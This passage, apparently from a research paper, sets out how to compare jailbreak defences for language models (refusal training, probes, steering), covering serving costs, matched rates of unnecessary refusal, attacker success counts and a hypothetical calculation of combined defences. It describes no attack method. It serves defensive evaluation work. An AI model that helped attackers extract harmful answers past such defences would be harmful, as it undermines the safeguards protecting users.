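Suppose that extra refusal training costs as much as answering 10 million requests. It would add 1% to the cost of serving 1 billion requests, about the same as the probe-based cascade, but 20% to the cost of serving 50 million. The operators of a large service and a small one could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same experiment. The calculation should also include the cost of collecting labels, particularly for probes, which need new training for each model.

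The defences would also have to inconvenience harmless users equally. Developers can adjust a detector's threshold or the steering strength α to achieve this. Training has no equivalent setting, so researchers would have to train several versions, from lenient to strict, and compare those whose rates of unnecessary refusal match the other defences. They should count every harmless request that gets a refusal or a noticeably worse answer, whatever the cause. Steering can make answers worse without causing refusals, so they would also need to measure the model's general ability. The harmless requests should include both ordinary traffic and hard negatives, because a defence can do well on one and badly on the other.

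Attackers should have equal time and access against each defence, and the score should be the number of useful harmful answers they obtain. This score reflects both refusals learned in training, which a count of flags would miss, and answers that a probe stops halfway, which a count of refusals would miss.

Finally, the researchers should test the defences together. In a hypothetical example, attacks succeed 20% of the time with no added defence, 10% with better training alone and 8% with a probe alone. The probe therefore stops 60% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. If it also stops 60% of those that get past the training, using both reduces the success rate to 4%. If the probe already catches every attack that the training stops, the rate with both stays at 8%, and adding the training to the probe gives no further protection against these attacks.
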